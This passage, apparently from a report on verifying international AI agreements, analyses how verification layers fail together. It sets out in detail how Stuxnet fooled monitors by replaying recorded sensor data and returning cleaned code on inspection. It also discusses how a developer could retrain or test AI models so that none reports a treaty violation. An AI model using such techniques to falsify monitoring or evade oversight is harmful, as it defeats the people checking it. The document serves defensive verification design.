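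In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the seeds with a separate program. The start time for the widely used P-256 curve was in the early hours of 16 August 1997.

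The result makes a backdoor much less plausible because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Valsorda generously allows the NSA to have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, which gives about a billion options, or 2³⁰. Two cryptographers had described a way to exploit a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it required a choice of 2⁷⁰ seeds, about a trillion times as many. The procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, which remains unexplained, but the allowance for 16 curves covers this. Valsorda also cites a 2015 argument that the NSA was unlikely to know of a weakness that outside experts had failed to find in 15 years, a period that has since grown to 25.

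The two standards differ in practice in whether outsiders can check how the constants were chosen. Nobody could confirm that the points in Dual_EC_DRBG were random or, for 26 years, that the seeds were. Parties to an AI agreement could avoid this problem by generating constants together in public, for instance by hashing random numbers that each side has committed to in advance. This would rule out a planted constant, but it would not protect against a mathematical discovery that breaks the whole method, or against a large quantum computer, which could break ECDSA whatever the seed.

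### Faster discovery of flaws by AI

Anthropic's model traced the seeds in under half an hour, after human searchers had failed for years. This solved a historical puzzle without breaking any system, but another result from 2026 concerns a real weakness. According to an Anthropic article quoted by skybrian in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was a candidate for a US standard.

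The run of attacks on confidential computing in 2026 is weaker evidence. DDRop and Mior both became public in September, but the research groups behind them had published similar attacks in 2024, so the timing alone does not suggest that AI was responsible.

Faster discovery matters to a layered scheme even if flaws in different layers are independent, because it makes the periods in which each layer is broken more likely to overlap. Suppose the Prover finds λ usable flaws per year in a layer, at random times, and each stays open for T years. The layer then has at least one open flaw for a fraction

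1 − e^(−λT)

of the time. With one flaw every two years and six months to repair each, λT is 0.25 and the layer is broken 22 percent of the time. Three independent layers are all broken 1.1 percent of the time. If AI makes discovery four times faster and repair takes as long as before, each layer is broken 63 percent of the time, and all three are broken 25 percent of the time. These inputs are invented, but they show how quickly a gap between discovery and repair can erode a stack. If repair also became four times faster, the figure would return to 1.1 percent.

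Flaws in different layers may not be discovered independently. A new AI model can examine the firmware of the chips, taps and sensors in the same week, so discoveries may cluster around its release. A Prover that is also a leading AI developer might have a stronger model than the Verifier, and would have a strong incentive to keep any flaws it found secret.

AI can also help defenders. Reviewers found the attack on HAWK before anyone depended on the method, whereas ROCA stayed in certified products for at least five years. A tap or sensor with a few thousand lines of code has a limited number of flaws, and intensive AI review before installation might find most of them. The outlook is worse for AI chips, because their designs are enormous and their hardware cannot be repaired after manufacture.

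### Revoking keys and dividing control over them

The owner of a compromised key can revoke it by announcing that others should no longer accept it, which works well for one device. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a server certify the processor's unique identifier and withdraw the certificate if something goes wrong, without waiting for the chipmaker. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. The scheme is meant to prove that a trustworthy organisation controls the server, and it does not cover attacks by people with access to that organisation's machines. For a treaty, an international body would have to issue the certificates instead, after inspecting and sealing each server.

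Revoking a vendor's central key is much more disruptive, because every device that depends on it stops being trusted at the same time. A key fused into the silicon may be impossible to replace. The Verifier also has to learn of the theft. In the Microsoft case, that took a month even after the group had begun using the key. Replacing keys regularly limits the damage from unnoticed thefts. Old reports can remain credible if the Verifier received their hashes before the theft, since the thief cannot insert a forged report among them.

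Dividing a signing key into shares, so that several holders must cooperate to sign, makes the key harder to steal. Suppose three organisations each hold a share, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing it to the Prover. If any two shares are enough to sign, the Prover can forge a signature with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent if one organisation held the whole key.

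The rule is weaker if the Prover is one of the three holders, because it then needs only one of the other two shares. Its chance of getting one is 9.75 percent, a higher risk than with a single neutral holder. Requiring all three shares lowers the figure to 0.25 percent but lets any holder block an urgent repair. Split authority also protects only keys that people control, not the attestation key inside a chip, the kind of key TEE.fail extracted. If all the holders generated their shares with the same faulty library, one flaw could expose every share.

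### A second algorithm, patches and replacement

A second algorithm protects against a break in the first. ROCA affected about 760,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia updated cards remotely to use elliptic curves instead of RSA, which was possible because the chips already supported both. A verification device could go further and sign every report with two methods based on different mathematics, one conventional and one designed to resist quantum computers. The Verifier would accept a report only if both signatures were valid, so a later break of a method like HAWK would not be enough to forge one. But if both private keys are in the same memory, an attacker who can read that memory gets both.

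Patches can fix software flaws, though patching can be slow. According to The Hacker News (2026), AMD's firmware fix for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in December, and customers then have to get the update from the server maker. A Prover that wanted to exploit the flaw would have no reason to install the patch quickly. The Verifier would normally rely on attestation to confirm that the Prover had installed it, but Shen and Qin's attack removes that assurance on Milan processors.

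Patches cannot fix some flaws. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. AMD has occasionally fixed flaws outside its stated scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, from AMD, lists fixes from December 2025 for a physical attack other than TEE.fail. But as of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix for TEE.fail.

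The remaining option is to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues put the cost of 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. States would probably hesitate to spend so much to fix a flaw that the Prover might never have exploited. Manufacturing the new chips would also take time, during which the old ones would either stay in use with weaker checks or sit idle. If the flaw is in the server's main processor, as with TEE.fail, the owner could keep the AI chips and replace only that processor, but the replacement would have to be free of the same weakness.

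Monitoring devices are far cheaper to replace than AI chips. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If each server had one monitoring tap costing $5,000, replacing all the taps would cost about $63 million, compared with $3 billion for new chips. This favours a design in which the Verifier relies most on devices it can discard, and the taps use different processors, libraries and signing keys from the AI servers. The parties could also stock spare taps of a second design, so that if the first had a flaw, they could replace those taps without waiting for new ones to be made.

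## Stuxnet and the falsification of several monitoring channels at once

Several monitoring channels can fail together when their readings pass through one control system, even if the foundries are honest and the keys are safe. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malware designed to damage centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, while the plant's screens kept showing normal operation. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010. Many experts suspect the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

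### The controllers at Natanz

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. At Natanz, Iran ran them in groups of 164 called cascades, each arranged in 15 stages. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the Iranian model, the IR-1, broke so often that Iran built an unusual protection system around it. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the pipes so that the others could keep running. Each closure raised the gas pressure in the remaining machines, so every stage also had an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure rose too high.

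Industrial controllers, small computers that read sensors and operate valves or motors, ran this equipment. The Siemens S7-417 operated the valves and read the pressure sensors of up to six cascades. The smaller S7-315 set the speed of the motors in a single cascade. The control-room screens displayed values from the controllers' memory and had no direct connection to the sensors.

### The valve attack and the speed attack

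The earliest known version of Stuxnet attacked the valves. Someone submitted it to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody understood what it was until years later. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, reconstruct the attack from the code:

1. Stuxnet waited, for about 30 days, until the cascades were running steadily.
2. It recorded the controller's inputs once a second for 21 seconds.
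3. It began to replay the recording and closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of six cascades. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out.
4. It waited up to about two hours for the pressure to exceed five times the expected value.
5. It opened most of the larger valves, blocked any further changes for about seven minutes, and then reset itself.

Along the way, Stuxnet opened the valves of one stage to obtain a real low-pressure reading, which it used in the later false data.

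The replay hid the attack from the automatic protection as well as the operators. Stuxnet sat between the electrical signals and the controller's normal program. That program kept running, but it detected no fault because it received the recorded inputs, and the program's commands to the valves no longer had any effect. The exhaust valves were a further obstacle to the attack because each had its own small pressure controller. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the sensors' calibration so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal.

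A later version, from 2009, attacked the motors. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, this version monitored them for about 13 days, then commanded them to speed up from roughly 1,064 to 1,410 revolutions per second for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and speed up again, which took 50 minutes. The cycle then repeated. During each attack, the malware suspended the controller's normal program, including a routine that ran every tenth of a second and may have handled emergency shutdowns.

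The two analyses differ on what the operators would have seen. According to Symantec, Stuxnet recorded normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner finds no such replay in the speed attack and considers it unnecessary. While the normal program was suspended, nothing updated the speeds in the controller's memory. The display would have kept showing the old speeds, which would have looked right because the motors normally ran at a constant speed.

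| | Valve attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known version | 2007 | 2009 |
| Controller | S7-417 | S7-315 |
| Source of damage | Gas pressure | Changes in rotor speed |
| Controller's normal program | Ran on false inputs | Suspended |
| Values on display | A 21-second recording in a loop | Old speeds, either replayed or frozen |
| Length of each attack | Up to about two hours | 15 or 50 minutes |

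Stuxnet also falsified the results of the most obvious check on a controller, reading back its program. Engineers did this from a Windows computer, and Stuxnet had replaced the software library that the computer used to communicate with the controller. When an engineer requested an infected part of the program, the replacement library removed the malicious code from the copy it returned. A Verifier that read a monitor's firmware only through the monitor's own software could receive a clean copy in the same way.

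### How much damage Stuxnet did

Stuxnet's code is good evidence of what the attackers intended, but not of what happened. The Langner Group (2011) treats the code as fact and events at Natanz as speculation. Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected or whether the valve attack broke anything.

The usual estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which draws on reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran replaced about that many machines in late 2009 or early 2010, and at least 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant had a major problem around the same time. The code also contains speeds that fit the IR-1 centrifuge. An official had told the authors' institute in 2008 that the IR-1's nominal speed was 1,064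 revolutions per second, and at 1,410 the rotor would probably fly apart.

Other facts weaken the link. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the types of motor drive that Stuxnet looked for, and they considered whether badly made parts might explain the failures instead. They also doubted that the rotors would reach the most extreme speeds before each attack ended. Up to 10 percent of IR-1s broke in a normal year. At 10 percent a year, a plant with 8,700 of them would lose about 430 in six months without any attack, so Stuxnet might account for little more than half of the 1,000.

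In October 2011, their institute, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), later reported that the malware led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges, a more confident claim than the original evidence supports. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The number destroyed matters little for verification, because the code alone shows how one program could falsify several channels.

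### Why agreement between the readings was not evidence

An operator at Natanz could see pressures from many parts of a cascade, the state of each centrifuge and whether there were any alarms. During the valve attack, all of this information came from the same compromised controller. Normal readings seemed to confirm each other, but they would have agreed whatever was happening in the pipes. In an attack tree, that controller would be a minimal cut set with one member.

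Backup controllers would not have helped, because a backup protects against a hardware fault in the main controller but not against malicious code that reaches both. Langner thinks Iran probably used a version of the S7-417 built in redundant pairs, and the attack code includes routines for this version.

Suppose a Verifier starts with a 50 percent suspicion of a violation. Each sensor misses a violation 10 percent of the time, and an honest facility always produces normal readings. If there is a violation, there is a 20 percent chance that the Prover controls the data path and makes every reading on it look normal. One normal reading then lowers the Verifier's suspicion from 50 to 22 percent. Three normal readings from the same path lower it to 17 percent, and a thousand would leave it at 17 percent. Normal readings from two sensors on separate paths, each with an independent 20 percent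 risk of Prover control, lower it to 7 percent.

Repeated calculations can agree because they share the same error. The Hacker News (2026) describes fast16, malware from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculation software. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found that it was meant to spread through a whole facility so that the computers there would produce equivalent errors. Anyone who checked a result on a second infected machine would have got the same wrong answer. A Verifier would have the same problem if it re-ran declared AI work on two clusters with the same corrupted software.

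### Evidence from outside the controllers

Warrick reports in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that the IAEA had cameras at every entrance to the plant to guard against nuclear cheating, and that inspectors later examined each item that passed through. Over about six months, the cameras recorded workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment. Diplomats with access to the IAEA's files put the number of centrifuges removed at 900 to 1,000. Stuxnet could not change this count because the cameras did not depend on the controllers.

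The camera footage did not show why the centrifuges were removed. Inspectors who examined the machines could not tell why they had failed, and Iran told them that the centrifuges had been idle and needed refurbishing. A camera at a door also records a loss only when someone carries out the broken machine, which may be weeks or months after the attack.

The plant's output of enriched uranium nevertheless rose between November 2009 and February 2010. One diplomat told Warrick that Iran was determined not to let the IAEA's reports show a drop. Iran could keep up production by replacing broken machines quickly and feeding more gas into the cascades. An accurate outside channel can therefore fail to reveal a problem if the operator can offset the problem's effect on what the channel measures.

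Langner points out that staff could also have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The malware left traces on the plant's network too, because an infected monitoring computer contacted the controllers every five seconds for data that the normal program did not use. Staff could have found both signs if they had looked, but they had little reason to suspect sabotage in a plant where centrifuges broke all the time.

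### Sensor paths in an AI data centre

A data centre's figures for power, temperature, cooling and chip activity may all come from one place, though a Verifier might count them as four checks. Most AI servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that collects readings of power, temperature and fan speed, often including readings from the AI chips. Industrial controllers similar to those at Natanz often run the pumps and chillers. Operators commonly combine data from both kinds of controller in one monitoring program, which the Prover would administer.

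If the Verifier receives only the output of that program, the Prover can falsify all four kinds of reading within it. The Prover would not need malware, since recalibrating a meter is ordinary maintenance. Baker and colleagues therefore want the parties to vet dedicated sensors extensively, but they list finding or designing suitable ones as an unsolved problem.

Separate sensors protect the Verifier from false calibration. For instance, the Verifier could clamp its own current sensor around a supply cable and ignore the Prover's meter. But several sensors of the same type may share a weakness. At Natanz, extra pressure sensors monitored the points where gas entered and left each cascade, and the attackers could use one trick on all of them because they were the same product. Even two unrelated power sensors would miss hidden servers that drew electricity through a third cable.

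To stop the Prover from altering good measurements in transit, the Verifier also needs a separate data path, such as a dedicated line from each sensor to a sealed recorder. Passive optical splitters could do a similar job for network traffic. The paths must stay separate during maintenance. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, but contractors' laptops and memory sticks probably carried Stuxnet inside. The S7-417 and S7-315 controllers did different jobs, but both were open to attack through the same Siemens engineering software. A technician who used one laptop to update the Prover's meters and the Verifier's recorder would reconnect the two paths.

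Unpredictable challenges are effective at detecting replayed data. The Verifier could order certain racks to switch between a known job and idling in a random pattern, and check that power and temperature follow. With 20 intervals, each on or off with equal probability, an old recording has about a one in a million chance of matching the pattern. Such a challenge might also have exposed the valve attack. An operator who ordered a valve to move would have seen no response on the screen, because the order had no effect and the display was repeating old data.

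A Prover that knows the pattern can calculate the expected readings and supply them almost at once, which works better than replay. The challenge is useful only if the Verifier measures the response through a path the Prover does not control. Like the random audits, the challenge also needs random numbers the Prover cannot predict.

Physical laws provide a further check, because readings of different quantities have to be consistent. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove. For a water-cooled data centre,

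heat removed (watts) ≈ 4,186 × water flow (litres per second) × temperature rise (°C)

Servers that use 10 megawatts heat a flow of 240 litres per second by about 10°C. If the Prover claims they use only 8 megawatts, which would warm the same flow by about 8°C, it also has to falsify the flow or a temperature. This is easy if one program handles the power, flow and temperature readings, since it can use the same formula to invent figures that agree. The comparison becomes a real obstacle once at least one of the measurements comes from the Verifier's own sensor and data path.

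Measurement errors limit this method. At 100 megawatts, an error of 2 percent could hide 2 megawatts, enough for about 2,000 H100s. The Verifier also cannot use heat or power to distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted job of the same size. Even to notice a job of a different size, the Verifier would need to predict the power use of the declared work, which Baker and colleagues also consider an open problem.

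### Deceiving an owner and deceiving an outsider

A cheating Prover has several advantages over the makers of Stuxnet, because it owns the data centre and deceives an outsider, whereas they had to deceive the plant's owner. Stuxnet's makers had to learn the details of a secret facility and get their code inside. Langner believes they also needed a working test cascade with real uranium hexafluoride, and estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. A Prover already knows its own data centre and can rehearse there. Iran's engineers could open any cabinet or replace any controller, but a Verifier may do only what the agreement allows.

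The Verifier has some advantages over those engineers because it expects deception and is looking for violations that last much longer. The speed attack ran for 65 minutes every 54 days or so, about 0.08 percent of the time. Even 1,000 reliable measurements of the true speed at random moments would have had only a 57 percent chance of catching it. If a Prover used its chips for a forbidden training run 10 percent of the time, 44 equally reliable spot checks would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one session.

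Iran and the IAEA are a closer parallel to Prover and Verifier. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran never let the IAEA examine the plant's control equipment in detail, so the inspectors relied on their own cameras and on what passed through the doors. Verifiers could count AI chips entering and leaving a data centre in the same way. This would help detect secret transfers, but a forbidden training run leaves no broken machines to count, and the resulting model can leave the building over a cable or on a few storage drives.

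Stuxnet also differs in that nobody on the staff at Natanz had to know about the deception, and those who carried it inside probably did so unwittingly. A Prover that falsifies its own readings needs at least a few employees who know about it, though those few may be enough if one management system handles all the readings.

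## Insiders and witnesses shared by several layers

Insiders may have access to the equipment of several technical layers, and all three personnel layers (whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence) rely on witnesses for information. A Verifier therefore wants few people to have access to its equipment, but many to know about any violation.

### One administrator with access to several layers

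Suppose that one of the Verifier's administrators installs the network taps, calibrates the power sensors and keeps the register of seals. If the Prover has a 2 percent chance of recruiting any given person (an invented figure), it has a 2 percent chance of being able to defeat all three safeguards. If a different person does each job, the Prover has to recruit all three, and if each attempt succeeds or fails independently, its chance is 0.02³, or 0.0008 percent.

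People often have wider access than their job titles suggest. Edward Snowden, who copied a huge number of secret files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, had worked there as a system administrator, a job that gives access to many other people's files. In a 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA said he had also captured a password that a colleague typed at Snowden's computer. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. A dependency map should therefore record who could use each account in practice, as well as who is supposed to.

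Chip factories have a similar problem. An expert told Baker and colleagues that many people would normally know about a change to a chip's masks, because software enforces approvals and several people have to sign off. But Dorschel and colleagues warn that one person with access to the layout files could alter them unnoticed. Both may be right if the approval software covers official changes and an administrator can bypass it. A state could also order everyone involved to sign off on a change.

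### Who would know about a violation

Baker and colleagues list the likely witnesses to each kind of violation. A false declaration would involve AI researchers, the officials who ordered it, and specialists who defeat the technical checks. Undeclared work in a known data centre would also involve the staff who manage the cluster. A hidden data centre would have the most witnesses, because builders, guards, suppliers and finance staff would also know something about it.

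All three personnel layers depend on the same people. The whistleblower programme asks them to come forward, interviewers question them, and intelligence agencies try to recruit them. If the Prover restricts a project to 50 loyal people and watches them closely, it weakens all three layers at once.

Of these layers, intelligence gathering depends least on witnesses' courage, because an agency can intercept messages or hack computers without anyone's help. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But a small, closely watched team sends fewer messages to intercept.

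The technical layers may also share witnesses. A Prover that wanted to break chips, taps and sensors would probably need hardware security researchers, and might assign the same ones to all three. Experts interviewed by the RAND team estimated that there are 100 to 200 such researchers in the United States and at least 200 in Europe. A Verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and offer each a chance to report.

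### How fear makes witnesses fail together

Suppose that 100 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1.05 percent chance of reporting it, a figure chosen for illustration. By the same formula as for random audits, the chance of at least one report is about 65 percent. Suppose instead that the state intimidates its staff half the time, and that each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting without intimidation and a 0.1 percent chance with it. The average is still 1.05 percent, but the chance of at least one report is now 87 percent without intimidation and 10 percent with it, or about 48 percent overall.

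| People who know | Independent, 1.05% each | Intimidated half the time | Always intimidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 65% | 48% | 10% |
| 287 | 95% | 62% | 25% |
| 1,254 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 71% |

The last two rows use the contributor counts from the GPT-4 and Gemini papers, though many contributors would not know about a violation. Correlation makes little difference in very small groups, which are unlikely to produce a report anyway. It does the most damage in large projects, where a Verifier would otherwise feel safe. The last column is the most relevant to a determined state, because a Prover that can choose when to cheat will do so when its staff are afraid.

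One historical case suggests that even 0.1 percent may be too high. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the programme, later said it had about 30,000 staff. Western governments had suspicions but little inside testimony until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. At 0.1 percent each, 30,000 people would have produced about 30 reports. However, many of the staff knew only a cover story, and other informants may have stayed secret.

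The same fear also makes the three personnel layers more likely to fail together. The next table uses the whistleblower figures from the 100-person example and invented figures for interviews and intelligence. It assumes that the layers fail independently at any given level of intimidation.

| Chance of detection | No intimidation | Intimidation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 87% | 10% | 48% |
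| Interviews | 60% | 5% | 33% |
| Intelligence | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| At least one layer | 97% | 31% | 64% |

A Verifier who knew only the three average detection rates and multiplied the miss probabilities would expect a 77 percent chance of detection, but the actual chance is 64 percent. If the Prover always intimidates its staff, the chance is 31 percent, mostly from intelligence.

### Staff counts and automation

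Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and 712 to Gemini, in each case only some of the model's contributors. For Meta's Llama 3, they counted 222 core contributors out of 529. The companies define these groups differently, and the lists probably leave out many potential witnesses, such as data centre staff.

Automation may make such numbers obsolete. In a stock-market filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The filing does not define a "contribution", according to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Claude's share of the work to develop new Anthropic models, a broader measure, rose from roughly zero in February to 26 percent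 by September, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026).

Engineers still direct and review the work and can notice a violation, so these figures do not mean that 90 percent of the witnesses are gone. But someone who reviews 45 times as much code probably knows less about each part of it, and a secret project could run with far fewer engineers than in 2024. If a violation that once needed 100 people now needs 10, the chance of a report in the independent case falls from 65 percent to 10 percent.

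Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved even if AI engineering becomes fully automated, including leaders, builders and maintenance staff. These potential witnesses help most with detecting hidden data centres, which someone has to build and supply, and least when the Prover misuses a declared data centre, where the building and its staff are already in place and only the software has to change.

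### Whether AI systems could be witnesses

An AI system that does most of the work may also have the most information about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. The Prover could remove this training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of research could probably make the AI systems of that time refuse to violate international agreements. They warned that doing this for much more capable systems might be as hard as aligning AI in general.

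Threats against a family would not silence an AI system, but its developer could silence it by changing how it works. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that an AI agent has at least two masters, its user and its producer. The user can watch its behaviour and perhaps adjust it, while the producer can also inspect and modify its internal operation. In the hardest case for verification, the producer is part of the Prover.

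All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so one round of retraining can change every copy. They also share whatever guided their training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. A Prover could change its own equivalent document so that no copy would report a violation. It could also test one copy on thousands of invented violations and learn how to divide the work of a real one so that no copy recognises it, a rehearsal that no state could carry out with a human engineer.

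A standard formula shows how little extra copies add. If N sources have errors with pairwise correlation ρ, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent sources. However large N becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 among copies of a small language model that answered factual questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 copies made almost no difference. Across different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten models worth about 2.2. Much of the correlation came from preference training, which teaches models to give the kind of answer that people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

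Using models from different companies is also an incomplete solution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests overlapping training data as one reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different providers. If that trend continues, more accurate AI witnesses would also be less independent.

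Some pairs of models are more independent than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their answers. The pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning gave no such benefit. All four studies tested answers to questions, and willingness to report a violation may follow a different pattern.

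The Verifier would also have to know that it was questioning the right model. Scher and Thiergart propose using Confidential Computing to confirm that a model under evaluation is the same one that the developer trained or deployed. The AI witness would then depend on the chip's security features. Anyone who could forge the chip's reports could present a harmless model in its place, so the on-chip layer and the AI witness would fail together.

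False reports are also a problem because thousands of copies of a model might misread the same innocent task. Slavkovik and colleagues propose screening each report against logs, then sending it to internal compliance staff, an independent auditor and finally a regulator, with a shortcut for urgent cases. That order suits a company that wants to correct its own mistakes, but in a treaty, going to internal staff first would warn the Prover, which might also have written the logs.

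### Spies and suppliers on the inspecting side

The Verifier's own people can fail in the same way. Aldrich Ames, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, information from Ames led to the exposure and execution of at least ten CIA and FBI sources. Ames had spent much of his career in the CIA's Soviet and East European division and could betray them all, so an analyst who counted them as separate channels would have overestimated their independence. He also passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying, which is a reason not to rely heavily on interviews.

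If a verification agency kept whistleblowers' names, interview notes and intelligence reports in one archive, a spy could expose witnesses from all three layers with a single theft. News of the theft would frighten people who had not yet spoken.

A single supplier can compromise many states at once. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Customers trusted a product from a neutral country, and a foundation in Liechtenstein hid the company's real owners. Two customers could not have discovered the rigging by comparing their machines, because both had bought from the same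 company.

Very few of Crypto AG's employees knew the secret. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and questioned him for nine months, but he had nothing to reveal. Interviews can fail even when the witness fears the interviewer rather than his employer. According to the CIA's internal history, Iran soon resumed buying the machines, so suspicion alone did not protect the country.

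### Safeguards against insiders and silence

Suppose a two-person rule is in place and a Prover has a 2 percent chance of recruiting each person. If the two chances are independent, it has a 0.04 percent chance of recruiting both. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula for two layers gives 0.63 percent, about 16 times as much. The chances may well be correlated for colleagues who share a boss, a workload and a mess hall. US missile-launch officers work in pairs so that nobody can launch alone. In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that it had suspended 92 of them at Malmstrom base in Montana on suspicion of cheating on proficiency tests, or of knowing about the cheating and not reporting it.

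Honest people can also neglect the same check. In August 2007, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. Several teams should have inspected the missiles before take-off, but about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the warheads. Part of the cause may be the shirking that Sagan described, in which each team relies on the others.

Pairing inspectors from rival states should make their failures less correlated, because an American and a Chinese inspector have less reason to cover for each other. Control of their equipment has to be divided between states too, which raises further questions. The United Nations commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s had multinational teams, but US intelligence secretly used its monitoring equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. The revelation in 1999 damaged its credibility, and the UN replaced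 the commission later that year. The inspected state may also influence who is on the team. In 2023, Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

Rotating staff limits how long a corrupt insider can do damage, but it gives more people access. If each person has an independent 2 percent chance of being corrupt, keeping one technician for five years carries a 2 percent risk, while bringing in a new one every year carries a 9.6 percent risk that at least one is corrupt. Rotation therefore helps against tampering that someone has to maintain, such as adjusting a sensor every week, but makes a one-time theft, such as copying a signing key, more likely. It can also give a spy access to new secrets. The CIA moved Ames to Rome and later to its counterintelligence centre, where he found new material to sell.

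Separating duties avoids this if technicians rotate only within one layer and never learn the other layers' passwords. The Verifier would also need separate administrators for the access system, since whoever issues badges and accounts can undo every other separation. These rules require more staff, and a small inspectorate might struggle to find enough skilled people.

Protected reporting has to work even when the state is trying to prevent it. Baker and colleagues note that financial regulators already obtain large fines with the help of whistleblowers, but those regulators have courts and police on their side. Someone under video surveillance, or with a compromised computer, cannot safely use ordinary encrypted messages. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to a building that the Verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length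 of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by a longer visit. An employee could check the Prover's declarations on a screen that neither side's representative can see.

The Prover might send impostors or leave out people who know something relevant. The Verifier could compare the staff list with publications and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether the number of staff is plausible. These checks would work better for a well-known AI company than for a secret military unit whose members publish nothing. The largest suppliers also can't practically send everyone, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have about 100,000 employees. If the Prover caught the Verifier using the visits to recruit spies, the visits would stop, which would end both the whistleblower and interview layers.

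Reducing fear may raise the chance of a report more than increasing rewards does. In the 100-person example, if higher rewards double the reporting rate among people who are not intimidated, from 2 to 4 percent, the overall chance of a report rises from 48 to 54 percent. If asylum for witnesses and their families instead raises the rate among intimidated people from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the overall chance rises from 48 to 63 percent.

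## Estimating correlation with common-cause failure models

The correlations in the examples so far, such as 0.3 for two colleagues whom a Prover might recruit, were invented. Nuclear engineers have tried to estimate real ones since the 1970s, when they began to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged about 1,600 cables. The fire disabled several redundant cooling systems at once, which should almost never happen if their failures are independent. A Verifier could borrow the engineers' models of such failures, although they were designed for accidents rather than opponents.

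### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed the simplest model in the mid-1970s. A share β of each component's failures comes from causes that strike the whole group, and the remaining failures are independent. For n verification layers that each miss a violation with probability q,

P(all miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

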